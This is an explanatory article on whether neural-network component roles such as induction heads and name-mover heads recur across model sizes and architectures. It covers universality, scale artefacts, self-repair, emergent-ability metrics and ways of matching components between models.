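# Do component roles in neural networks hold across model sizes and architectures?

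## What is a component role, and why check it in more than one model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that a training procedure sets automatically. Developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. To find out what a model has learned, people have to look inside it after training.

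Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often report that one part of a network does one job. For example, one neuron responds to curved lines in a picture, or one attention head repeats a name from earlier in a text. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can measure and switch off separately, and its role is the job it does. A role is always defined by a test, so a head has the role of copying names if it passes a stated test for copying names. Most of these reports are based on one model or a handful, so the role may not exist in other models.

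### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave an account of what happens next that much later work has adopted. One vector per token position runs through the whole model, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. After *L* layers the stream at a given position is a sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

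$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is the output of the attention part of layer *k*, and $m_k$ is the output of its feed-forward part. A final matrix converts $h_L$ into logits, one score for each token that might come next. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term and see how the scores change. Removing a term also changes the later terms, since later layers compute from the altered stream.

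Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token position to another. For each position, a head computes three short vectors called the query, the key and the value. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier position, the more weight the earlier position's value has in what the head adds to the stream. The full grid of these weights is the head's attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer act independently and add their results separately, so a single head can count as a component.

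Feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers) process each position separately. They consist of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Many neurons respond to more than one thing, which makes the single neuron a less obvious unit of study. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the leading explanation, superposition, which is the idea that a network may store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a set of neurons that overlaps with the sets for other concepts. Many researchers therefore now study features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that a separate learning method extracts.

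Models differ in their number of layers, stream width, heads per layer and total parameters, which tend to grow together. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott uses the example of Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters and six layers of four heads each. GPT-3 has 96 layers. The stream is hundreds of dimensions wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. A single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so bigger models generally have more heads, not just wider ones. Models also differ in design. In Llama 3, several query heads share one set of keys and values (grouped query attention), and DeepSeek-V3 has feed-forward layers made up of many separate "experts", only some of which run for each token.

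### What it takes to say that a head has a role

The best-known role in a language model is the induction head. Suppose a text has mentioned Petra Lindqvist once and the name "Petra" now appears again. A good guess for the next token is "Lindqvist" (treating each name as one token). Two heads in different layers produce this guess together. The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Lindqvist" records that "Petra" came just before. At the second "Petra", the query of the later head, which is the induction head, matches this information. The induction head therefore attends to "Lindqvist" and raises that token's logit. The two heads form a circuit, a small set of connected components that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on one task.

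Because the two steps have to happen in order, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. This is one of the clearest cases of a model's size determining whether a role can exist.

Reading a head's mechanism off the weights is much harder in large models with feed-forward layers, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition based on behaviour. A head counts as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and its output raises that token's logit. Random tokens rule out help from memorised phrases. A head can pass this test whatever computation it relies on, with or without a previous-token head of the kind that Elhage and colleagues analysed.

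Attention patterns are the easiest evidence for a role to collect, since one pass through the model yields all of them. They show where a head takes its information from, but not what it writes into the residual stream. That output depends on other weights, which Elhage and colleagues found to be completely separable from the weights that set the attention pattern. A head could attend to "Lindqvist" every time without changing the prediction. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore treats attention behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for establishing what a head does.

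Ablation tests how a head affects the model's output. The researcher replaces the head's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model does. Barez and colleagues express the result as a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of the ablated model's performance to the intact model's. If a model completes 90% of repeated sequences correctly when intact and 18% with a head ablated, the head's necessity score for that task is 0.8.

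Such a number can mislead in either direction. Removing almost anything from a network may do some damage, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the loss with the loss from ablating the same number of random components. A small loss is ambiguous too, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one (the hydra effect), making a head seem unimportant even though it normally contributes to the task.

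Activation patching is more selective, and the test task known as indirect object identification (IOI) shows how. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The researcher also runs the model on a sentence in which the second "John" is "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". They then repeat the original run with one head's output swapped for its output on the altered sentence. With *M* as the measure of performance, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the head's effect is

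$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{original run with the head's output swapped})$$

If the gap falls from 3 to 1, the effect is 2. Because the sentences differ in a single name, this change measures what the head contributes about that name, whereas ablation measures the combined effect of everything the head does. Researchers can also patch in reverse, swapping the output of everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit alone sustains the behaviour. Saying that a head does a particular job is an approximation. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

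None of these tests shows that the head does *only* this job. A component's specialisation is how far it serves one role and no others. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring it as the component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a list of control behaviours. The result depends on the list, and a short list of easy controls will make almost any head look specialised.

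The circuit found for a task can also depend on the test sentences, even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the circuits behind different variants of the same task, such as IOI with three people in the sentence. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in the remaining seven neither did. So when a role seems to be present in one model but not another, researchers first have to rule out a change in prompts as the cause.

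### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the claim that component roles recur across models. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) traces it to 2015 work by Li and colleagues, who asked whether separately trained image networks learn the same things. Most later work cites the wording from *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

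The essay's evidence came from four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). All four had neurons that detect curves and neurons that respond to a coarse pattern on one side and a fine pattern on the other. Olah and his co-authors rightly called this evidence anecdotal. Both examples are low-level features, and researchers already accepted that the first layer of such networks learns much the same filters everywhere. The essay also explains that correlated activity between two networks proves little, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same pictures. Proper evidence would require finding the same features in several models and then showing that the same weights connect them.

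Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the universality hypothesis into two forms. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share common principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They trained small networks to compose elements of a finite group, for example to work out which rearrangement of five objects results from doing one rearrangement after another. Mathematicians can write such elements as matrices, so that composing two elements amounts to multiplying their matrices. The networks learned to turn the inputs *a* and *b* into matrices *ρ(a)* and *ρ(b)*, multiply them, and give each candidate answer *c* a logit equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of *ρ(abc⁻¹)*. This trace is largest when *c* equals *ab*.

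A group has several basic sets of matrices that a network can use for this task, and the networks differed in which they used. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two of six possible sets explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Networks trained from other random starting points used different selections of sets, in different numbers and in a different order. A paper on the first network alone could have concluded, with support from every ablation, that networks solve this problem with those two sets, and it would have been wrong about the next network. Chughtai and colleagues conclude in favour of weak universality and against the strong form. However, their task has several workable solutions by construction, and language may leave a network less choice.

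Whether the strong form holds also depends on what counts as "the same". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) says that the hypothesis lacks an operational definition, and proposes that two training runs have the same features if some rotation of one model's activations aligns them with the other's. Allowing a rotation is reasonable, because rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *On the geometry and topology of representations* studies modular addition, a special case of the group task, and argues that circuits earlier work treated as different differ only in appearance. For language models, Barez and colleagues find that attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models support the weak form. They find less support for the strong form, because the evidence for it usually rests on similarity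 measures that recent studies have shown to be fragile.

Much research planning depends on the answer. Chughtai and colleagues write that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small models will transfer to the models people use, but if it fails, effort should move to automated methods that can work on those models directly. *Zoom In* describes a range of possibilities, from a "periodic table of visual features" to a field where researchers study a few important models and hope the models stop changing every year. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) places the field between these extremes, with some circuits universal and many specific to a model or a task.

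Opinions differ on how bad it would be if component roles did not hold across models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) holds that without universality, understanding language models would be practically doomed, because every network could have its own procedure for every task. *Zoom In* says the lack of universality would not be completely fatal to research on circuits. This seems the better judgement, because a circuit verified in one model would still be a true description of that model, although nobody could reuse the work on other models.

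Suppose a developer builds a tool that raises an alarm when the activity of a few heads indicates some unwanted behaviour, and then releases a larger model. The developer cannot transfer the tool by reusing the heads' numbers because, as Trott points out, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. If heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 handle noun phrases in one Pythia-14M, there is no reason to expect the same two heads to do so after retraining from a different random start. If strong universality holds, the developer could look up the corresponding heads in the new model and reconnect the tool. If only weak universality holds, they would know what kind of mechanism to look for but would have to rebuild the rest. A tool connected to the wrong heads would still produce readings, so the developer could mistake the lack of an alarm for evidence that the behaviour is absent.

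### Two objections to seeking general claims

Trott, who proposes several ways of matching components between models, responds to two reasons researchers might give for thinking that none of this concerns them.

One objection is that interpretability describes individual cases, as a biographer or a clinician might, and does not need general laws. Trott grants that generalisation would then not matter, but replies that the field does aim to find universal circuits, and that near-universality would make its work far more tractable. This is a fair description of the field, but wanting general laws does not mean they can be found. The objection does apply to some real work. Someone auditing a single model before its release needs to know only about that model, though they will face a new version before long. But the objection does not justify drawing conclusions about "language models" in a paper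 that examines only one.

The other objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in any new model on demand, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott answers that a theory of what makes two models alike would still be scientific progress, and that researchers would need a shared vocabulary to make sense of the many results. These points may not persuade a developer working to a deadline, and the objection has some basis because automated tools have become faster. ACDC, an early method, requires a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching, a later method, estimates the importance of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass.

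There are better reasons to resist it than Trott's. An automated search starts from a task and a set of prompts that somebody chose, and the 136 pairs of task variants show how much the result can depend on that choice. Results from different models are also not automatically matched, since *What, Where, and How* (2026) notes that the features extracted from two models have no built-in correspondence. Using the same method on both models, it found the structure of computer code in early layers of a DeepSeek model and in late layers of a Qwen model. Even a well-automated search of one would have given the wrong location for the other.

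The 2026 survey on alignment reports that circuit methods do not yet extend to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Most of the evidence on attention heads comes from open models of up to about 12 billion parameters, so anyone who cites it when discussing a frontier model is already generalising. Developers also cannot search a model that does not exist yet. To predict whether next year's model will still have the heads that a monitor reads, they must rely on a general claim about which roles recur.

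## How can model size alone make a component look specialised?

A role can appear in a large model but not in a small one for two reasons. First, the models may compute in different ways. For example, induction heads need two attention layers, so a one-layer model cannot have them, whatever test researchers use. A real role that exists only within some range of model sizes is called a size-bound role. Second, the models may compute in the same way but appear to differ because of how many components they have or how researchers measured them. This is called a scale artefact, and it can also hide a role, so that the role seems to disappear as models grow.

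A size-bound role and a scale artefact can look identical on a chart of scores against model size. But a size-bound role means that some findings from small models will not carry over to larger ones, while a scale artefact only means that the measurement needs repeating more carefully. Size can mislead researchers in at least five ways, and several can operate at once.

### More heads give a higher top score

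Researchers often look for a role by scoring every head on a test and examining the highest scorers. The scores are noisy, partly because the test uses a limited number of prompts and partly because heads differ in many ways unrelated to the role. Because of this noise, the highest score is likely to be higher when more heads are scored.

Take the extreme case in which no head has the role and every score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected top score among *n* heads is

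$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

where *φ* is the normal density and *Φ(x)* is the probability that one score falls below *x*. For a model with 144 heads (12 layers of 12) the answer is about 2.6 standard deviations. For one with 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32) it is about 3.2.

The difference is more striking when researchers use a cut-off. Each head has a 0.135% chance of scoring more than three standard deviations above the mean, so we expect about 0.2 such heads in the smaller model and 1.4 in the larger. The chance of finding at least one is 18% in the smaller model and 75% in the larger. Neither model has any specialised heads, but a researcher who used this cut-off to identify them would probably report none in the smaller model and one or two in the larger.

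Real scores are neither normally distributed nor independent. The gap between the models widens if extreme scores are more common than a normal distribution implies, and narrows if heads tend to score alike. In either case, the problem mainly affects weak roles whose scores lie close to the cut-off, because a gap of 0.6 standard deviations is too small to make a head look like a strong induction head.

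Searching for many roles at once adds to the problem, just as testing for many abilities does in research on whole models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives the example of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million), and a few may show a sudden improvement with size by luck.

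### Several heads can share a job or stand in for one another

Suppose one head in a small model adds 2.4 to the logit of the right answer, while eight heads in a larger model add 0.3 each, for the same total. A researcher who counts only heads that add at least 1 will find the role in the small model and report it missing from the large one.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found a milder case of this with induction. Xu scored heads by selectivity, which is how many times more strongly a head attends to the target token than to a typical other position. A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters had about six heads with a selectivity of 50 or more for induction, the highest at 681. Pythia-410M had eleven, the highest at 203. With a cut-off of 300, Xu would have found induction heads in the first model and none in the second. Yet Pythia-410M's eleven heads clearly performed induction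 together. The model completed 3.7% of the test sequences correctly when intact, 0.1% with the eight most selective heads removed, and none with all eleven removed. Only three of the eleven appeared in the top 30 of Xu's general ranking of heads.

The two models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the reason. The number of heads above the cut-off of 50 also does not rise steadily with size, since Pythia-1B has only three. The selectivity figures need some caution too. Xu's formula divides a head's attention to the target by the share an average position would receive. With 256-token test sequences, the result cannot exceed about 255, so the reported 681 must come from a different baseline. Xu may have used the head's measured attention to other positions as the baseline, as another part of the paper does.

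In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that larger models involve more components. They searched Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks. The number of components in the circuit correlated with model size (coefficients from 0.6 to 0.9). A larger circuit could mean that more heads share each step or that the model has added steps, and the count alone doesn't show which.

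When attention heads share a function, ablating them one at a time understates what they do. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a code word mentioned earlier in a story, and in one training run found four heads behind this ability. The intact model was right 84% of the time. Ablating any one of the four heads left accuracy between 60% and 83%, but ablating all four cut it to 15%. Ablating four other heads from the same layer made no difference.

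Single ablations can also understate a head's contribution because of the hydra effect, or self-repair, in which other components compensate for the ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that teaches a network to cope with missing parts by randomly switching some off during training.

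Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. They then replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, a method known as resample ablation. If nothing compensates, the logit should fall by the direct effect. Self-repair is the difference between what happened and this prediction:

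$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads, across several model sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, no single correction factor could convert an ablation result into a head's true contribution.

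Some self-repair does come from other heads taking over. In GPT-2 Small, three name-mover heads copy the right name to the output in the IOI task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that when these heads are ablated, backup heads copy the name instead, and heads that normally lower the logit of a name the model already favours lower it less. The label "backup" can itself be an artefact of the task, since Rushing and Nanda point out that these backup heads also move names in ordinary text without any ablation.

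Self-repair can also come from LayerNorm, without another component substituting for the removed head. Before the model computes the logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they describe the figure as a rough indication.

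Self-repair can also distort comparisons between roles. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that models do not seem to repair the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads. An ablation study could therefore rank induction heads above name movers partly because name movers have backups. They think self-repair does limited harm to circuit-finding within one model, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they would be found even if their effects were greatly underestimated. Self-repair is more likely to distort comparisons between sizes, because a head near the cut-off may pass in one model and fail in the next.

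### A model has to be able to do the task

Ablating a component reveals little about its role in a task the model cannot do. Tigges and colleagues left Pythia-70M out of their analysis of the IOI circuit because it does not learn the task. They found name-mover heads in all the models they analysed, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Finding no name movers in Pythia-70M would not have shown that small models solve the task by another method, because this model does not solve it. Early training checkpoints have the same problem, and Tigges and colleagues describe circuits found at checkpoints with poor task performance as generally not meaningful.

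A model can also perform well enough to include in a test but too poorly to give precise results. In Xu's induction test, OLMo 1B, an open model from another family, ranked the right token first in only 20 of 2,000 sequences, or 1%. This is real ability, since random guessing among the roughly 9,900 possible tokens would succeed about 0.01% of the time. Removing OLMo's three induction heads reduced the 20 successes to one, while removing three random heads from the same layers raised them to 44. The random removal therefore changed the score by more than the removal Xu wanted to explain. The scores moved in opposite directions, which supports Xu's account of the induction heads, but a result based on so few successes needs repeating on an easier test.

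### An all-or-nothing score turns gradual growth into a jump

Measurement can also make a gradual change look sudden. The best-known argument about this concerns the abilities of whole models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and his co-authors replied that many apparent jumps come from the choice of metric.

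Their argument starts from the observation that a model's average error on the next token tends to fall smoothly with size. They write this error, the cross-entropy loss, as a power law in the number of parameters *N*, with constants *c* > 0 and *α* < 0. The probability of getting one token right is then

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

If an answer has *L* tokens and counts as correct only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly $p(N)^L$, where $p(N)$ is the probability that a model of size $N$ gets a single token right. This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which the paper says is untrue. Suppose four models of increasing size get each token right with probability 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. On five-token answers, the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 3 to 2, 1 and 0.25, while accuracy rises from 1% to 8%, 33% and 77%. On a test of only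 50 questions, the smallest model would probably score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the larger models.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic problems with GPT-3 models of four sizes. The jump appeared when they scored whole answers as right or wrong. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. Larger test sets also showed that even the smallest model was above chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's most probable option is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to come from the analysis, but not that emergent abilities are impossible.

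The most substantial reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same data and compared task performance with pre-training loss, the model's average prediction error on its training text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The threshold remained when they also scored the exam questions with continuous metrics.

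One of those metrics was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one at random has an expected score of 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model does better than chance. A smoothly improving Brier score can therefore mean that a model has become less overconfident without getting better at the task.

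The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also objects, arguing that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show discontinuities after a change of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute concerns both a metric's mathematical form and what its scores mean for actual mastery of the task. This is a fair point about addition, where a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

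The two main positions are more compatible than they sound, because a real threshold can exist even where an all-or-nothing metric has exaggerated the jump in performance. Du and colleagues found that performance starts to improve at a certain point and then rises gradually.

The same problem arises for component roles whenever a researcher sets a cut-off. If the best head's selectivity is 40, 48 and 56 in three models of increasing size, a cut-off of 50 makes the role seem to appear suddenly in the largest. The number of heads counted as specialised also depends on the cut-off. In Pythia-1B, three heads count as induction heads under Xu's test at a cut-off of 50, six at 30 and eleven at 10.

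### Size changes along with other things

Accurately measuring a difference between small and large models may not show that size caused it. Larger models also differ in depth, width and head count, and they may have been trained on a different number of tokens per parameter. The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same data, about 300 billion tokens. That is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. A role found only in the larger models might therefore depend on their size or on their having fewer training tokens per parameter.

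Head count does not follow parameter count either, as these three models show:

| Model | Attention heads | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | about 1,900 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | about 730 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | about 300 |

If a role's top score rises from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M and falls again at Pythia-1B, the number of heads explains the scores better than the number of parameters does. With only the first two models, the number of parameters would look like the better explanation.

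The amount of training can change which head has a role. Pythia-12B finished training at 25 tokens per parameter, a ratio that Pythia-160M reached after 4 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that one of Pythia-160M's heads (head 6 in layer 4) was a name mover by about that point but stopped being one at around 30 billion tokens. That head would therefore count as a name mover in a comparison of the two models at equal tokens per parameter, but not in one at the end of training.

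Training can also make an ability look size-bound when it is not. Du and colleagues use an earlier finding that, with the number of training tokens fixed, loss falls with model size as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss that any size can reach, and $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ are constants. If a task needs a loss below some threshold *η*, models can do it only above the size

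$$N = N_0 \, (\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

The model size at which an ability first appears depends partly on the training data. Training on more tokens lowers the loss at every size, so the ability appears in smaller models. LLaMA-13B, for instance, can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on exam questions because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data. If a component's role supports an ability of this kind, more training could also make the role appear in smaller models.

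### Controls

To rule out high scores that arise by chance, researchers need to know what the same heads would score if the role did not exist. Xu built such a baseline by measuring attention to a randomly chosen position instead of the correct one, 500 times per model. In Pythia-160M, 26 heads (18.1%) scored above the baseline's 99th percentile, where chance would give one or two. However, removing just two heads cut the model's induction accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%, so most of the 26 were probably not needed for the task. A fixed percentile also lets more chance results through in larger models, about ten among 1,024 heads. It is safer to compare a model's top score with the highest of an equal number of baseline scores, then retest the top-scoring head on new prompts. An untrained network of the same shape can serve as another baseline, since some apparent features turn up even there.

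Heads that share a job should be ablated in groups. Xu lowered the selectivity cut-off step by step, removing every head above it, until performance stopped falling. This took two heads in OLMo 1B and eleven in Pythia-1B. Each group also needs a matched control of random heads from the same layers, drawn more than once because results can vary widely. In Pythia-1B, the first random draw for the group of eleven raised induction accuracy from 4% to 36%, and eight more draws gave results from 0.65% to 28%.

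The type of ablation also matters. To limit misleading self-repair, Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the LayerNorm factor fixed or avoiding replacement with zero, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. Xu's ablations replace head outputs with zero, so they would be worth repeating with resample ablation.

Task competence is simpler to check. A study should report each intact model's score on the task, the score expected from guessing, and the number of correct answers behind each percentage. If a model performs at chance, the study should record the component's role in that model as "not testable" rather than "absent".

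To avoid artificial jumps, researchers can rescore the same model outputs on a continuous scale. Tigges and colleagues measured everything this way, using differences in logits or probabilities between right and wrong answers. Researchers should also work out what a model with no skill would score, because of the problem with the Brier score. Publishing the scores of all heads lets readers try other cut-offs for assigning roles.

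Confounded variables are the hardest to deal with, because nobody can change only a model's size. Comparing models at equal loss removes much of the difference in training. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, models of different sizes with the same loss performed almost identically on all twelve benchmarks. Pythia allows such comparisons because it includes 154 checkpoints from each model's training. The method works only for models with the same training data and tokeniser, which is one reason why pooling sizes from several families causes problems. Models that perform equally well may also use different mechanisms, so researchers still have to test the role in each model. The choice of models can also rule out the number of heads as an explanation. Pythia-160M has 144 heads and Pythia-1B has 128, so if a role is much stronger in the larger model at equal loss, the number of heads cannot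 be the reason.

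## How can we tell that two models contain the same component?

Before comparing a role across two models, a researcher has to decide which component of one model corresponds to which component of the other. Looking up the same layer and head number does not work, even if the models share a design and training data. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its *H* heads,

$$a_k = \sum_{i=1}^{H} o_{k,i}$$

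where $o_{k,i}$ is the output of head *i* in layer *k*. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so exchanging all the weights of heads 1 and 2 would leave the model's output unchanged on every text. Twelve heads can stand in 479,001,600 different orders, and training from a random start has no reason to produce one rather than another. Trott allows for a few unusual designs in which a head's place within its layer does mean something. The order of neurons within a feed-forward layer is arbitrary too.

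Layer numbers carry more information, because a layer can use only what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. They still aren't directly comparable between models of different sizes. Layer 4 is two-thirds of the way through the six-layer Pythia-14M but one-sixth of the way through the 24-layer Pythia-410M. Researchers therefore often use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers.

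### Five kinds of correspondence

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare cells from different animals. They group cells by the genes they express, what they respond to, when they are active and what they connect to. Trott proposes five comparable ways that components of two models can correspond.

| Axis | What the two components share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They pass the same test of what they do | Heads in models of many sizes pass the test for induction |
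| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | Several specialised circuits start to form after 2–10 billion tokens |
| Positional | They occupy the same layer or relative depth | Induction heads tend to occur at similar relative depths |
| Relational | They connect to the same kinds of component | Induction heads use what previous-token heads write |
| Configurational | Their weights or activations have the same geometry | Networks trained on clock arithmetic place numbers around a circle |

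(The last example is not Trott's. It comes from the studies of modular addition discussed below.)

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. The other axes add confidence, because two heads that pass the same test are less likely to match by accident if they also form at the same time and connect to the same kinds of head. This is sensible if the extra evidence is independent of the test. For example, finding a previous-token head is additional evidence if the researcher identified the induction head using only the behavioural test of Olsson and colleagues, but not if the researcher defines an induction head as one that works with a previous-token head.

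Components can also appear to match in function when they aren't specific to the task being tested. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters for the circuits behind six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions. The circuits were made up of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. For each task, they compared the accuracy lost by ablating its own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another, although the circuits for most tasks had passed the usual comparison with random components. A component that matters for addition in two models may therefore be one that both models need for many other tasks too.

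This result applies more to feed-forward layers than to attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers. Of the three heads, one attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to the tokens relevant to each task. The one clear exception to the general pattern was the set of components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to the circuit it was compared with. These were quite specific to addition, and ablating them removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Testing a proposed match on unrelated tasks would distinguish task-specific components like these from components that every task needs.

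### The answer depends on the level of description

Two networks can compute the same thing in ways that differ at one level of detail but match at another. The clearest examples come from small networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2).

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer trained on this task places the numbers around circles. With *p* numbers, the simplest circle puts *a* at the point

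$$E_a = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{p}, \; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{p}\right)$$

The network then adds the two angles. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles sum to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. Zhong and colleagues named this circuit the clock and found another, the pizza, which averages the two points instead:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{p} \left(\cos\frac{\pi(a+b)}{p}, \; \sin\frac{\pi(a+b)}{p}\right)$$

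The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction 210°, half of 420°, so later parts of the network can still recover the answer. But its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers. The numbers 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but they sit on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A pizza network therefore needs another circle with a different frequency, meaning a different number of turns as *a* runs through all its values. If the numbers go around twice, 10 and 4 land on the same point, so their midpoint has a direction again.

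Zhong and colleagues showed that training settings affect which of the two circuits a network learns, and that one network can contain both. A researcher comparing these circuits step by step would conclude that the networks solve the task differently. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both circuits carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

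The theorem concerns finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these sets of evenly spaced numbers is called a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both.

In McCracken and colleagues' account, a neuron narrows the answer in a similar way. Its response rises and falls like a wave over the possible answers, and it is active only when the right answer lies in the positive part of the wave. Together, neurons with different frequencies single out one answer. The researchers call the set of answers that each neuron leaves an approximate coset, because its members are similar under the neuron's wave but not strictly equivalent. The method therefore works even for a prime modulus that no frequency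 divides. On this account, clocks and pizzas are two ways of preparing the input to the same kind of neuron. After the researchers relabelled the numbers so that every wave had the same frequency, example neurons from a clock, a pizza and a plain feed-forward network looked alike.

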